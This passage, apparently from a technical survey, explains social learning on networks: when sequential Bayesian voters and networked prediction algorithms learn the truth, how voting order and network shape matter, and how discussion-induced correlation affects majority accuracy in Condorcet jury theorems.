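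## Sparse networks where each person decides once

People who vote one after another see so many earlier votes that they soon stop using their own signals. Someone who sees no earlier votes can rely only on their own signal, so their vote reveals it. Hiding earlier votes from a few people can therefore make everyone who votes after them more accurate.

Suppose each signal is right with probability 2/3, and a hundred people, whom economists call guinea pigs, vote without seeing anyone else's vote. Sofia sees all hundred votes and adds her own signal, so she is as accurate as a jury of 101 and is wrong with probability 0.0003. Everyone after her sees only her vote and copies it. In a population of a thousand, about 34 people are then wrong on average, nearly all of them among the first hundred. In a queue of the same size, about 200 are wrong on average. With only ten guinea pigs the average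 is about 124, because Sofia is wrong 12 percent of the time and nearly everyone follows her.

### Expanding observations

*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008; Gale and Kariv have a paper with the same title) studies an infinite sequence of Bayesians who each vote once. Person n sees the votes of some earlier people, chosen at random. Each person knows whose votes they see and the probabilities behind these random choices, but not whose votes the others saw. Learning here means that person n's probability of being right tends to 1 as n grows, so early voters may stay wrong.

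The network has expanding observations if, for every fixed number K,

P(person n sees nobody outside the first K people) → 0 as n → ∞.

If this condition fails, infinitely many people can count on seeing only the votes of a fixed, finite group. A finite number of votes can't make anyone certain, so learning is impossible even if private beliefs are unbounded. If the condition holds and private beliefs are unbounded, learning occurs in every equilibrium.

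The condition is easy to meet. It holds if everyone sees the person just ahead, or one earlier person picked at random. Everyone can also see the same celebrity, as long as they see someone more recent too. The network can even be split into separate parts, with odd-numbered people seeing only odd-numbered people and even-numbered people seeing only even-numbered ones. If the links are fixed in advance, the longest chain of observation leading to person n must grow without limit as n increases.

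In one family of networks, person n sees each earlier person independently with probability A/(n − 1)ᶜ. If c is below 1, later people see more and more others, and learning occurs if beliefs are unbounded. If c is 1, even late people see only about A others, and a share e⁻ᴬ of people (5 percent when A = 3) see nobody, so they can be no more accurate than their own signals.

### Why accuracy keeps improving

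Suppose the interviewers with normally distributed impressions vote in a line, and each sees only the vote of the person just ahead. The first is right with probability 0.841. The second could match this by copying the first, but does better by overruling the first when their own impression is strong enough, which raises accuracy to 0.903. The next three people reach 0.932, 0.948 and 0.958. With unbounded beliefs, a person can always receive a signal strong enough to justify overruling the person ahead, so accuracy keeps rising toward 1. With simple hints of equal strength, a contrary signal only balances the vote ahead, so accuracy stays at p.

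Acemoglu and colleagues extend this argument to other networks. Seeing more votes can't make a Bayesian less accurate, because they can ignore all but the most reliable vote. Suppose everyone from some point on is right with probability at least 0.9. With expanding observations, people much later in the order almost always see somebody from beyond that point, so their accuracy exceeds 0.9 by at least some fixed amount. Repeating this step raises the minimum towards 1.

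The argument doesn't require working out what each combination of votes implies about the state, and the implications can be surprising. In one of the paper's examples, six people each see only the first person's vote, and an eighth person sees all seven votes. If the first person votes 0 and the six split three to three, the eighth should be 96 percent sure that the state is 1, although most of the votes are for 0. Someone who sees the first vote is seven times as likely to contradict it when it is wrong as when it is right, so three dissenters are strong evidence against it.

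### When bounded beliefs are enough

If private beliefs are bounded, learning usually fails. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that it fails in three kinds of network: those where everyone sees all earlier votes, those where nobody sees more than one, and those where each person sees the votes of a fixed number of earlier people picked at random.

Learning can succeed, however, if some people see nobody. Suppose person n sees nobody with probability r(n) and all earlier votes otherwise. Learning occurs, whatever the signals, if r(n) tends to 0 but the sum of all the r(n) is infinite, as with r(n) = 1/n. Infinitely many people then reveal their signals, but they make up a vanishing share of the population. The same mechanism operated in the classroom queue when a few students ignored earlier choices. Learning this way can be very slow, since with r(n) = 1/n only about 14 of the first million people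 see nobody.

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that isolating a fixed set of people, such as those in prime-numbered positions, would not work, but this depends largely on how learning is defined. These people would be right only with probability p, however late they came, so the accuracy of person n would not tend to 1. Everyone else would see more and more independent signals and would learn. Since primes become rare, the population's average accuracy would still tend to 1.

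### Choosing who goes first

Lu, Chong and colleagues (2024) use average accuracy as their standard in *Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network*. They take a two-way network as given and ask in what order people should vote. Each person votes once, after seeing the votes of neighbours who have already voted. All signals are hints with the same competence p, so beliefs are bounded. The people are Bayesians who know the network and the voting order.

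A good order exists if, as the network grows, it contains a person v and a group S of v's neighbours such that

- no two members of S are linked to each other,
- S grows without limit but is a vanishing share of the population,
- without S, v is still connected to all but a vanishing share of the others.

The members of S vote first, and each reveals a signal. Then v votes, with the accuracy of a large jury. The rest vote in an order that spreads outwards from v, so that each can copy a neighbour at least as accurate as v. This last step can fail under majority voting, because less reliable neighbours may outvote the well-informed one.

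On an Erdős–Rényi random graph, a good order almost surely exists unless the network is extremely sparse or nearly complete. If the average number of neighbours stays fixed as the population grows, a constant share of people have no neighbours, and no order can help them. If half of all pairs are linked, a random order starts a wrong cascade with a probability that doesn't vanish, but a designed order works. Such a network with a million people should contain about thirty mutually unlinked people who share a neighbour. At p = 2/3, that neighbour would be wrong about 2 percent of the time.

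A nearly complete network has too few people who can vote independently. For example, if the share of unlinked pairs in a network of n people is 1/√n, there are almost surely no six mutually unlinked people, however large n is. Whatever order people vote in, only a few see fewer than two earlier votes. If those few are all wrong, everyone else follows them, and the chance of this doesn't shrink as the population grows. The same happens whenever the share of unlinked pairs falls like a fixed power of n. If it falls more slowly than every such power, a good order exists.

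Order matters even more in preferential-attachment networks, where each newcomer links to a fixed number k of existing people, favouring those who already have many links. If people vote in the order they arrived and k is at least two, a few wrong votes at the start can mislead everyone.

A random order also fails in every network with a bounded average number of neighbours. Someone with d neighbours votes before all of them with probability 1/(d + 1) and then has only their own signal, which is wrong with probability 1 − p. Their probability of error is therefore at least (1 − p)/(d + 1), which is 6.7 percent for four neighbours and p = 2/3.

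The order that works starts with some of the last people to arrive. Lu and colleagues choose an early arrival with many links, then have that person's latest neighbours vote first, limited to those nobody has linked to since they arrived. No two of these neighbours are linked, because the earlier one would then have gained a link. The well-connected person votes next, followed by the rest of the network.

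A good order can exist even if nobody has many neighbours. On the square grid, Lu and colleagues first build up a reliable vote at the root of a small tree of people and then spread it to everyone else. In another example, the butterfly network, people stand in rows of equal length and vote row by row. Everyone beyond the first row sees two people in the row before, whose votes depend on separate signals. If those two are each right with probability a, the next person is right with probability

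a² + 2a(1 − a)p,

because either both are right, or they disagree and the person's own signal decides correctly. At p = 2/3, accuracy in the first four rows is 0.667, 0.741, 0.805 and 0.857, and it tends to 1. The average rises slowly because the early rows are as long as the later ones. A butterfly with 21 rows has 22 million people, and about 6 percent of them are wrong on average.

Lu and colleagues also simulated majority voters with p = 0.7 on a real email network of 1,133 people. Average accuracy was 0.841 when people decided in a random order and 0.916 when people near two well-informed hubs had priority. A simpler designed order did worse than a random one on an artificial preferential-attachment network.

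### Why the best order is hard to find

*Maximizing Truth Learning in a Social Network is NP-hard* (Úradník, Wang and Gao, 2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can tell for every network whether there is an order in which people can decide that reaches a given average accuracy. The result holds for Bayesians and for majority voters. The networks in the proof include one-way links, so it doesn't directly cover the two-way networks of Lu and colleagues.

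The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about voting orders. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not-z". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

Each variable x becomes a cell of three people: a helper, one person labelled x and one labelled not-x. The two labelled people see each other and the helper. The helper should vote first, but the other two can vote in either order because the cell's total accuracy is the same. Whoever votes last sees two earlier votes and is correct with probability 0.936 instead of 0.9 when p = 0.9. Setting x to true corresponds to letting the person labelled x vote last.

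Each clause becomes three more people, who see one another. Each also sees the person in a variable's cell who carries the matching label. The clause's three people are more accurate on average if at least one of the people they see in the cells voted last, which means the clause holds. If p is close enough to 1, making one more clause hold adds more accuracy than having several true labels in the same clause. With ten clauses, p = 26/27 is enough. The best order then reaches a certain accuracy exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

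In this version of the proof, p must approach 1 as the formula gets longer. A second argument shows that the problem is also hard for Bayesians at any fixed p above √(7/8), or about 0.935. It is hard even to find an order whose accuracy is guaranteed to be within a certain small margin of the best. These are worst-case results, and simple methods can still find nearly perfect orders on many large networks.

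### Networks that learn in a random order

In practice there may be nobody to arrange the order in which people decide. *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* (Guo, Xiong and Gao, 2026) studies networks of Bayesians whose average accuracy tends to 1 when the order is random.

In an example from earlier work by Gal Bahar and colleagues, a network has a small group of celebrities and a large group of commoners. Every commoner is linked to every celebrity, and there are no links within either group. With a million commoners and a thousand celebrities, about a thousand commoners typically vote before the first celebrity does. That celebrity sees all their independent votes and is almost surely right, and the remaining commoners can copy the celebrity's vote.

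Any network that learns in a random order must contain larger and larger groups of mutually unlinked people as it grows, so a complete network can't learn. But Guo and colleagues show that adding guinea pigs to a complete network makes it learn, if a few of its members are each linked to many guinea pigs who have no other links. The added people can be a vanishing share of the population. A wrong cascade may start before the members with guinea pigs vote, but it rests on only a few signals, so a member who has seen many guinea pigs vote can break it.

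The added groups may even depend on a particular voting order, such as small trees whose members must vote from the outer branches inwards. Any one tree is unlikely to get the right order by chance, but with enough trees, at least one almost surely does, and its result spreads through the complete network.

Networks that learn in a random order also withstand small changes. If a person errs with probability ε, removing any k other people leaves that probability at most (k + 1)ε. The person votes before all k of them in 1/(k + 1) of all orders, so the probability of error within those orders can't exceed (k + 1)ε, or the overall probability would exceed ε. Removing the k people doesn't affect the person's vote in those orders, because they vote later. In a random order of those who remain, the person tends to vote later than in those orders, and voting later can't increase the probability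 of error.

For example, if the error is 0.1 percent, removing any nine people raises it to at most 1 percent, and the same bound holds for adding people. The celebrity network shows that the guarantee can't be much stronger. With k celebrities, the average error is at least of order 1/k, and removing all k of them leaves the commoners with no links.

A network that relies on a designed voting order can be much more fragile. Guo and colleagues describe one that learns only if signals are not too accurate. An adviser votes after seeing the votes of four isolated people, so the adviser is as accurate as a five-person jury. A large panel votes next, and each panellist sees the adviser's vote and that of one isolated helper of their own. A reporter then sees all the panel's votes but not the adviser's, and everyone else stands in a line behind the reporter and copies the reporter's vote.

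A panellist whose own signal and helper both contradict the adviser trusts whichever side is more likely to be right. The two signals together have odds of (p/(1 − p))². At p = 0.78 these are 12.6 to 1, slightly better than the adviser's, so the panellist votes against the adviser. The panel's votes then reveal many independent signals, and the reporter learns the truth. At p = 0.8 the odds are 16 to 1, slightly worse than the adviser's, so every panellist copies the adviser. The reporter then learns only the adviser's vote, and accuracy stays at 0.942 however large the network is. The switch occurs at p ≈ 0.7887. The proof overlooks one exception below this threshold. At p = 1/√2, a wrong adviser leaves the panel evenly split in both states, so the reporter can't tell the two states apart. Guo and colleagues also construct a network where learning occurs only above the same threshold.

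### Learning algorithms in a network

*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) drops the earlier assumption that each person has a separate piece of evidence that is useful by itself. Its agents are learning algorithms that predict a number y, such as a price, from measurements called features, which may be correlated in any way. Each agent sees only some of the features, along with the predictions of its predecessors in a one-way network without loops. In the basic version, each agent uses linear regression to find the weighted sum of these inputs with the smallest mean squared error, and passes on only its prediction.

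Information can get lost even with two agents. Suppose x₁ and y are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and x₂ = y − x₁. The two features together determine y, since y = x₁ + x₂. But an agent that sees only x₁ always predicts 0, because x₁ is independent of y. A second agent that sees only x₂ and this prediction can do no better than x₂/2, which has a mean squared error of one half. Mossel and Tamuz's two coin tossers had the same problem.

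A third agent that sees x₁ again would solve it by doubling the second agent's prediction to get x₂, then adding x₁ to get y. Depth, the length of the longest path through the network, is therefore important. On a long path, features that seemed useless at first can appear again after other agents have supplied the missing information.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this works in general if all the features keep reappearing. Suppose a path has D agents, and any M consecutive agents see all the features between them. If the features and the best weights are bounded in size, the last agent's error exceeds that of the best linear prediction from all the features by at most a constant times

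M/√D.

The proof uses the fact that an agent can always repeat its predecessor's prediction, so the error never rises along the path. Since the error also can't fall below zero, a long path must contain M consecutive agents over which it hardly changes. With linear regression, the mean squared difference between two successive predictions equals the fall in error, so these M agents all make nearly the same prediction. Regression also makes each agent's errors uncorrelated with its own features. Because the predictions are nearly the same, each agent's errors are nearly uncorrelated with the features of all M agents, so its prediction is close to the best linear prediction from those features.

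Halving this bound requires a path four times as long. Kearns and colleagues construct worst cases in which the excess error is at least of order M/D, so the error could shrink faster than the bound suggests. They extend the upper bound to more flexible models, such as decision trees and neural networks, by modifying the training procedure.

A wider network can't make up for too little depth. For every D, there is a set of features that together predict y perfectly, but if each agent sees only one of them, every agent in any network of depth at most D has an error of at least 1/(D + 1). This holds even for a hub that sees the predictions of any number of other agents. Sofia could rely on a hundred people who had seen nobody because each of their signals was informative by itself, whereas these features are informative only in combination. The worst case may be rare in practice. In experiments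 on two real data sets, predictions quickly approached the best possible as depth increased, but an agent's accuracy was also strongly correlated with the number of agents whose predictions fed into its own.

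## Votes cast after discussion

Condorcet's theorem is about the result of a vote, and people have usually talked to one another before voting. Discussion makes their errors dependent, and the accuracy of the result then depends on the strength and form of that dependence.

### Correlation and the vote share

Suppose n people each vote correctly with probability p. The covariance of two people's errors is the probability that both are right, minus the product of their separate probabilities of being right, with the state held fixed. Dividing it by p(1 − p) gives their correlation, ρ. If every pair has the same correlation, the share of correct votes has variance

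p(1 − p) · [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

As the group grows, the bracketed term shrinks towards ρ, so the vote share of a huge electorate varies as much as that of 1/ρ independent voters. At p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the correct side's vote share never falls below 15 percentage points, while its mean is only 10 points above one half.

If the share of correct votes never fell below one half, its variance could be at most (p − ½)(1 − p). A constant correlation between votes above 1 − 1/(2p) pushes the variance past this limit, so the probability of error doesn't approach zero as the group grows. At p = 0.6, this threshold is 1/6.

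With a weaker correlation, the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that in a large electorate everyone votes correctly a fifth of the time, and only 50.1 percent vote correctly the rest of the time. Each person is right with probability 0.6, the correlation is just below 1/6, and the majority is always right. If 50.1 percent becomes 49.9 percent, competence and correlation hardly change, but the majority is now wrong four times out of five. Braha and de Aguiar credit Kaniovski with the point that competence and pairwise correlation together don't determine majority accuracy. He calculated the best and worst accuracy possible for given values of both.

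Negative correlation between votes helps the majority reach the right answer. For example, if exactly one of three voters, chosen at random, is wrong on each question, each voter is right two thirds of the time and the majority is always right.

### When the average covariance vanishes

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, gives a general condition for large groups to be right. For a majority vote between two options, it is enough that every voter's competence exceeds one half by some fixed amount and that the average covariance between pairs of voters tends to zero as the group grows. The variance of the vote share then also tends to zero, so the share settles near the average competence. Krishna Ladha proved a similar result for two options in 1992, and Pivato extends it to plurality votes among several options and to medians and averages of numerical estimates.

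The condition can still hold when a few pairs of votes are strongly correlated, as long as most are not. If only neighbours' errors are correlated, it holds whenever the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. In a population of a million with 100 neighbours each, only one pair in 10,000 is a pair of neighbours. Even with the highest possible covariance between neighbours, the vote share at p = 0.6 would have a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. Some people can have very many neighbours, as long as such people are rare enough to keep the average low.

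The theorem can also hold when correlations reach beyond neighbours, if they fade quickly enough with distance. On the square grid, 4r people live exactly r steps from a given person, so it is enough for the covariance to shrink by any constant factor per step. On a tree where everyone has three neighbours, the number of people at a given distance doubles with each step, so the covariance must more than halve per step.

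A low average number of neighbours does not by itself keep people's errors from being correlated. In a star network, people have fewer than two neighbours on average, but if the outer people copy the centre, their errors are all correlated even though no two of them are linked.

Pivato also lets people average their opinions before the count, as in DeGroot's model. He states that the average covariance still vanishes if the total weight any one person receives stays below a fixed limit as the population grows. This is true if no two people's errors are negatively correlated, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the state is 1, and a coin toss decides which of two equal factions, A and B, holds the opinion 1 and which holds 0.2. The overall average is always 0.6, on the correct side of one half. If each member of B then adopts the opinion of a different member of A, nobody has influenced more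 than one other person, but the whole population ends up at either 1 or 0.2 and is wrong half the time.

### Opinion leaders and shared evidence

The simplest source of lasting correlation is a person whom many others follow. According to Braha and de Aguiar, Boland and colleagues showed in 1989 that one highly influential source can limit a group's accuracy, however large the group is.

For example, suppose everyone has competence 0.6, and each voter copies a leader with probability r and otherwise judges independently. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability 0.6(1 − r). If r is 0.1, this probability is 0.54, so the majority in a large group almost surely overrules the leader and is right. If r is 0.2, the probability is 0.48, so the majority is almost surely wrong whenever the leader is, which is 40 percent of the time. The correlation between two voters is r², which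 is only 0.04 when r is 0.2. Pivato reports that David Estlund found conditions under which leaders make a majority vote more reliable.

A shared source of information can have the same effect even when nobody copies anyone else. Suppose a large electorate has independent signals with p = 0.6, and everyone also reads the same news report, which is right 70 percent of the time. The report outweighs each person's own signal, so everyone votes with it. Each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls from nearly 1 to 0.7.

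Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that courtroom juries are always in a position like this. Condorcet's theorem treats each vote as a separate response to the facts, but jurors all respond to the same evidence. If the evidence points to the truth in 90 percent of cases, and each juror independently reads it correctly with probability 0.7, a single juror is right 66 percent of the time and the majority of an eleven-person jury is right 84 percent of the time. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to read the evidence correctly, but its verdict can't be right more than 90 percent of the time.

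Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, replace Condorcet's conclusion with a weaker one, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. They let competence vary between problems, because some problems come with misleading evidence that affects everyone. A large group is then right on the problems where competence exceeds one half and wrong on those where it is below one half.

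By the formula given earlier, adding two voters raises accuracy on an easy problem with competence 0.55 by exactly as much as it lowers accuracy on a misleading one with competence 0.45. So average accuracy doesn't fall with group size if, for every distance from one half, competence is at least as likely to lie that far above one half as that far below. Larger groups can do worse on average even when most problems are easy. If competence is 0.9 on 60 percent of problems and 0.45 on the rest, one voter is right 72 percent of the time and a very large group only 60 percent.

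Tilley (2014), in *N Angry Men*, considers the assumptions behind Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem implausible and sees no reasonable substitute for them.

### Copying in a complete network

These models take the correlation as given, whereas Braha and de Aguiar (2025) derive it from a process of discussion. Their model has n undecided voters and a few committed ones who never change their minds, α of them on the right side and β on the wrong side. The undecided voters have no signals of their own. At each step, one of them, chosen at random, copies the current vote of another random voter, undecided or committed. The undecided voters' votes are counted after a long time.

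Suppose k undecided voters currently favour the right answer. The number rises to k + 1 if the next person to update is one of the n − k who are wrong and copies one of the k + α who are right. Since the number changes by at most one at a time, in the long run it must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back. If π(k) is the long-run probability of k right votes, this gives

π(k) · (n − k)(k + α) = π(k + 1) · (k + 1)(n − k − 1 + β).

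Working upwards from k = 0 and making the probabilities add up to 1 produces the beta-binomial distribution:

π(k) = C(α + k − 1, k) · C(β + n − k − 1, n − k) / C(n + α + β − 1, n).

The same distribution describes an urn that starts with α white balls and β black ones, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. Each draw makes its colour more likely in later draws. Pivato notes that Sven Berg and Ladha had already used such urns to represent the contagion of opinions.

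With three committed voters on the right side and two on the wrong side, π(k) is proportional to (k + 1)(k + 2)(n − k + 1). Each undecided voter is right with probability 0.6, the same as if they had consulted only the five committed voters. The last column of the table shows the results if they consulted only those five, which would make their votes independent.

| Undecided voters | Majority right after copying | Majority right if independent |
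|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.643 | 0.683 |
| 101 | 0.684 | 0.979 |
| Limit | 0.6875 | 1 |

As the population grows, the density of the share x of right votes approaches 12x²(1 − x). The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the area under this curve from x = 1/2 to x = 1, which is 11/16, or 0.6875.

Condorcet's theorem doesn't hold in this network, even though everyone can observe everyone else, because people copy one contact at a time instead of counting votes. The correlation between any two undecided voters is 1/(α + β + 1), which is 1/6 here and doesn't depend on n. This is almost the same correlation as in the two electorates described earlier, although the majority was always right in one and right only a fifth of the time in the other.

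Braha and de Aguiar prove that if α exceeds β, the limiting accuracy of the majority is always higher than that of one voter. This is because a share x above one half is more likely than the share 1 − x, by a factor of (x/(1 − x)) raised to the power α − β. They also recover Condorcet's result as the number of committed voters grows. With thirty committed voters against twenty, the limit is about 0.92, and with three hundred against two hundred, it is above 0.9999.

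### People who sometimes do the opposite

Braha and de Aguiar (2026) add a contrarian tendency. An undecided voter copies the chosen contact with probability r and adopts the opposite vote with probability 1 − r. They prove that on a complete network with a fixed number of committed voters, for any r between one half and 1, the majority's accuracy tends to one half as the population grows.

This happens even if r is 0.99. Doing the opposite 1 percent of the time is equivalent to tossing a coin 2 percent of the time and copying otherwise. Among 10,000 undecided voters, someone who updates meets one of the five committed voters only about 0.05 percent of the time, so updates come from coin tosses about forty times as often as from committed voters. On average, the number of correct votes exceeds half the population by about 24, but it typically varies by about 350 by chance, so the majority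 is right only 53 percent of the time.

If the undecided voters had consulted only the committed ones, with the same contrarian tendency, each would have been right with probability 0.598, and the majority would almost certainly have been right. The collapse also depends on keeping the number of committed voters fixed. If that number grows in proportion to the population, Braha and de Aguiar's formulas imply that the majority's accuracy tends to 1 despite the contrarians.

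Two more theorems cover complete networks with any odd number of undecided voters greater than one. If each voter is right more often than not after the discussion, the majority is more accurate than a single voter. But if the committed voters favour the right answer and people copy others more often than they go against them, the majority is less accurate than it would have been without discussion.

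### Random, ring and scale-free networks

For other networks, Braha and de Aguiar use an approximation and simulations. They first consider a random graph in which each undecided voter has d undecided neighbours on average and can also consult every committed voter. The approximation replaces each person's actual neighbours with an average sample of the population. The formulas for the complete network then apply, with α and β both multiplied by (n − 1)/d.

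With 501 undecided voters and d = 8, five committed voters have as much influence as about 312 would have on a complete network. A voter who updates consults one of the five 5 times out of 13, compared with 5 times out of 505 on a complete network. When three of the five are right, the majority's accuracy is above 0.99 under the approximation.

The simulations reduce the committed voters' influence so that people consult them as often as on the complete network, which isolates the effect of the network's shape. Every network has 501 undecided voters, who have about eight neighbours on average. On the ring, each voter's neighbours are the four nearest people on either side. A small-world network is the same ring with a few links, 1 percent in the main comparison, moved to random people. A scale-free network has a few hubs with very many links. For each value of r, Braha and de Aguiar simulated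 1,000 networks of each random kind and ran the ring 1,000 times.

When the committed voters' influence is equivalent to five against two on a complete network, the complete-network formula gives a majority accuracy of about 0.55 at r = 0.8 and 0.89 at r = 1. The accuracy on simulated random graphs was close to the formula's. Scale-free networks had higher correlations between voters and a less accurate majority, and the opposite was true of rings and small-world networks. The small-world advantage over random graphs shrank as the share of moved links rose from 1 to 20 percent. On all four kinds of network, the majority was more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than it would have been without discussion.

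Braha and de Aguiar suggest that hubs act as secondary opinion leaders. In the model, individual voters are equally accurate on the ring and the complete network, so the difference between the two networks must come from correlation. When r = 1, individual accuracy is the same on every connected network.

### Whether the counter should look at the network

If discussion has made some votes redundant, giving them less weight might make the result more accurate. Suppose 60 people all copy one member of their group, another 40 vote independently, and every voter has p = 0.6. The 60 always form the majority, so the result is right 60 percent of the time. Counting them as one voter would leave 41 independent votes and raise the accuracy to about 90 percent. Pivato cites a related 1986 argument by Guillermo Owen that an indirect vote resembling an electoral college can be more reliable than a direct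 one if voters are correlated within groups.

In *Should social network structure be taken into account in elections?*, Conitzer (2012) concludes that the best rule is one person, one vote. He assumes that the probability of the observed votes is a product of two kinds of factor: those reflecting each person's tendency to vote for the truth, and those reflecting how each person's vote fits with the neighbours' votes. If the second kind is the same whichever answer is true, it cancels out when the two answers are compared. If voters are also equally competent, the comparison depends only on the number of votes on each side.

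The assumption rules out many of the processes described so far. On the star and the network of cliques, for example, an observer who knows the network can sometimes recover the truth when the majority is wrong. Conitzer himself warns against relying too much on the result, and gives a different model in *The Maximum Likelihood Approach to Voting on Social Networks*. In it, each link is a conversation that independently favours the truth with probability p. Each person votes with the majority of their own conversations, and the vote counter sees only the votes.

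In Conitzer's example, sixteen people each have three neighbours. Eight of them form two separate cliques of four and all vote 0. The other eight form a ring, with each person also linked to the one opposite, and all vote 1. The vote is tied, but the evidence very slightly favours 0 at p = 0.6 and favours 1 at p = 0.9.

One of the two groups must be entirely wrong, so each of its members had at most one conversation that favoured the truth. When p is high, the most likely case is that four conversations favoured the truth and each member took part in one of them. The members can be paired up in nine ways in the cliques but only seven in the ring, so the cliques are more likely to be the wrong group. At p = 0.6, cases with fewer conversations favouring the truth matter more, and the ring is more likely to be wrong. Weights based only on network position therefore cannot be right for every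 p.

In *Inferring True Voting Outcomes in Homophilic Social Networks*, Doucette, Tsang and colleagues keep Conitzer's first model but assume that neighbours are more likely to agree on the truth than on a mistake. Links between people who agree then count as evidence for their shared answer. Suppose each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 1.5, and each link between two people who agree multiplies them by 1.2. A ten-vote lead alone gives odds of 58 to 1, but the minority's answer becomes more likely if the minority has 23 more such links than the majority.

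Doucette and colleagues report that this method is often more accurate than a simple majority on simulated and real data. They justify the assumption by saying that true opinions tend to have better arguments behind them. If people instead agree because they belong to the same close-knit group, the method could give a shared mistake extra weight.

### Sharing evidence before the vote

*Communicate and Vote* (Janssens, 2022) studies people who exchange their original signals with some of the others and then vote. At one extreme, nobody shares anything, as in Condorcet's theorem. At the other, everyone learns every signal, so the majority is no more accurate than each of its members. Janssens takes this second case from Peter Coughlan's model of jury trials. Between these extremes, Janssens shows that the majority of a very large group is almost surely right if p is above one half and everyone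 hears from the same number of people, so that every signal reaches equally many voters. On a random network, some signals reach more people than others, so Janssens calculates how likely the numbers are to be close to equal.

When all signals are equally accurate and both answers are equally likely at the start, Condorcet's count already makes the best use of the signals, so exchanging them cannot make it more reliable. Discussion can improve the count if people know different facts about the question, or if the first votes summarise the evidence badly, as on the hiring committee where most interviewers favoured even bad candidates. Braha and de Aguiar describe a later model by Dietrich and Spiekermann in which exchanging evidence can make majorities more accurate, or less accurate if people count widely shared evidence more than once.

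People may also choose what to disclose. Braha and de Aguiar also describe a model by Ding and Pivato in which Bayesians reveal private evidence round by round to persuade others of their own current beliefs. All the evidence comes out only under special conditions, such as the presence of neutral participants.

The amount of discussion can also affect accuracy. Janssens reports simulations by Ulrike Hahn and colleagues in which people keep receiving new signals and tell others their opinion only when they are confident enough. Groups that communicated a moderate amount were more accurate than their individual members, but groups that communicated a lot were significantly less accurate than those that communicated little or not at all.

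## How fast groups learn and how hard the reasoning is

The learning theorem for two-way networks gives no upper bound on how long people must keep voting, and it assumes they can work out what every vote implies about other people's signals.

### How far evidence has to travel

Evidence moves one step per round, so a signal can't affect a distant person's vote until it reaches them. The network's diameter is the largest number of steps between any two people. For 10,000 people, it is 9,999 on a chain and 198 on a square grid. On a random network where everyone has four neighbours, which is almost certainly a good expander, it is typically about 11. Most people on the grid also have four neighbours, but those neighbours share many of their own neighbours, so each further step reaches few new people. On the random network, each further step reaches roughly three times as many new people as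 the one before.

At p = 0.6, a person needs only about a hundred of the 10,000 signals to be right 98 percent of the time. That many lie within 50 steps of a person on the chain, 7 on the grid and 4 on the random network. These distances give minimum learning times, because votes don't pass signals on intact.

If n people each start with a yes-or-no signal, the best known general limit is that fewer than n · 2ⁿ rounds of voting can reveal anything new. That is about 10,000 rounds for ten people and 10³² for a hundred. The limit holds because there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of signals, and each informative round lets at least one person tell more of them apart. Once a round helps nobody do so, no later round can either. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, trace this limit to work by Geanakoplos and say that nobody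 knows whether a better one exists.

### When new signals keep arriving

Economists have found sharper results for a different model, in which everyone receives a new signal before every vote. Each person would eventually learn the truth even alone, so the results concern how fast people learn. The chance of being wrong in round t falls roughly like e^(−rt), where r is the speed of learning. If a person alone learns at speed r₁, then n people who shared all their signals would each have n times as much evidence and learn at speed n · r₁.

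Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, study myopic Bayesians on a complete network who see every vote but only their own signals. They prove that the speed never exceeds a constant that depends on the signals but not on the size of the group. The constant is the average log-odds that one signal contributes in favour of the true state (or the smaller of the two averages, if the states differ). With normally distributed signals it equals 4r₁, so four people who share their signals eventually do better than a million who see only votes. For a group of n, the formula in the paper simplifies to

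speed ≤ 4n/(√n + 1)² · r₁,

which is 1.4 times the speed of a lone person for two people and 3.3 times for a hundred.

To see what holds the group back, suppose a hundred interviewers meet the same good candidate every day, and by bad luck they all vote to reject at first. Each unanimous vote strengthens the case against the candidate, because any interviewer with strong enough evidence would have dissented. The threshold of evidence needed to dissent therefore keeps rising. In the long run, it rises 82 percent as fast as an interviewer's own evidence for the candidate does on average. If the threshold rose faster, hardly anyone would dissent even from a wrong verdict, so agreement would mean little and the threshold's rise would slow. If it rose more slowly, continued agreement would be very convincing and would push the threshold up faster.

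Harel and colleagues call this rational groupthink. They prove that if a group agrees on the wrong answer for long enough, every member's own signals almost certainly point to the truth. By contrast, a lone person who is still wrong after a long time has had misleading signals. Adding people hardly increases how fast the group learns because, although a larger group has more potential dissenters, each needs stronger evidence to dissent.

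This result concerns the long run, but if the quality of each signal stays the same as the group grows, a large complete network is almost surely right by the second round. Harel and colleagues therefore also consider groups whose signals get weaker as the group grows, so that each round's signals together are as informative as one impression in the earlier hiring example. In a very large group, everyone then almost surely sticks with the majority of the first votes for any fixed number of rounds. That majority is right about 79 percent of the time. If people shared their signals, they would be right 84 percent of the time in the first round and 99.9 percent in the tenth.

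Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, extend the speed limit to every strongly connected network. Let L be the log-odds of the strongest possible signal. In any Nash equilibrium, everyone learns at the same speed, which is at most 2L regardless of the network's size and shape or how patient people are. If each signal is right with probability 0.9, a thousand people on such a network can't learn faster than ten people who see one another's signals, so at least 99 percent of the thousand's evidence is lost. The limit is looser for weak signals. When each signal is right with probability 0.6, it allows about forty times the speed of a lone person, whereas the limit for myopic people on a complete network is about four times.

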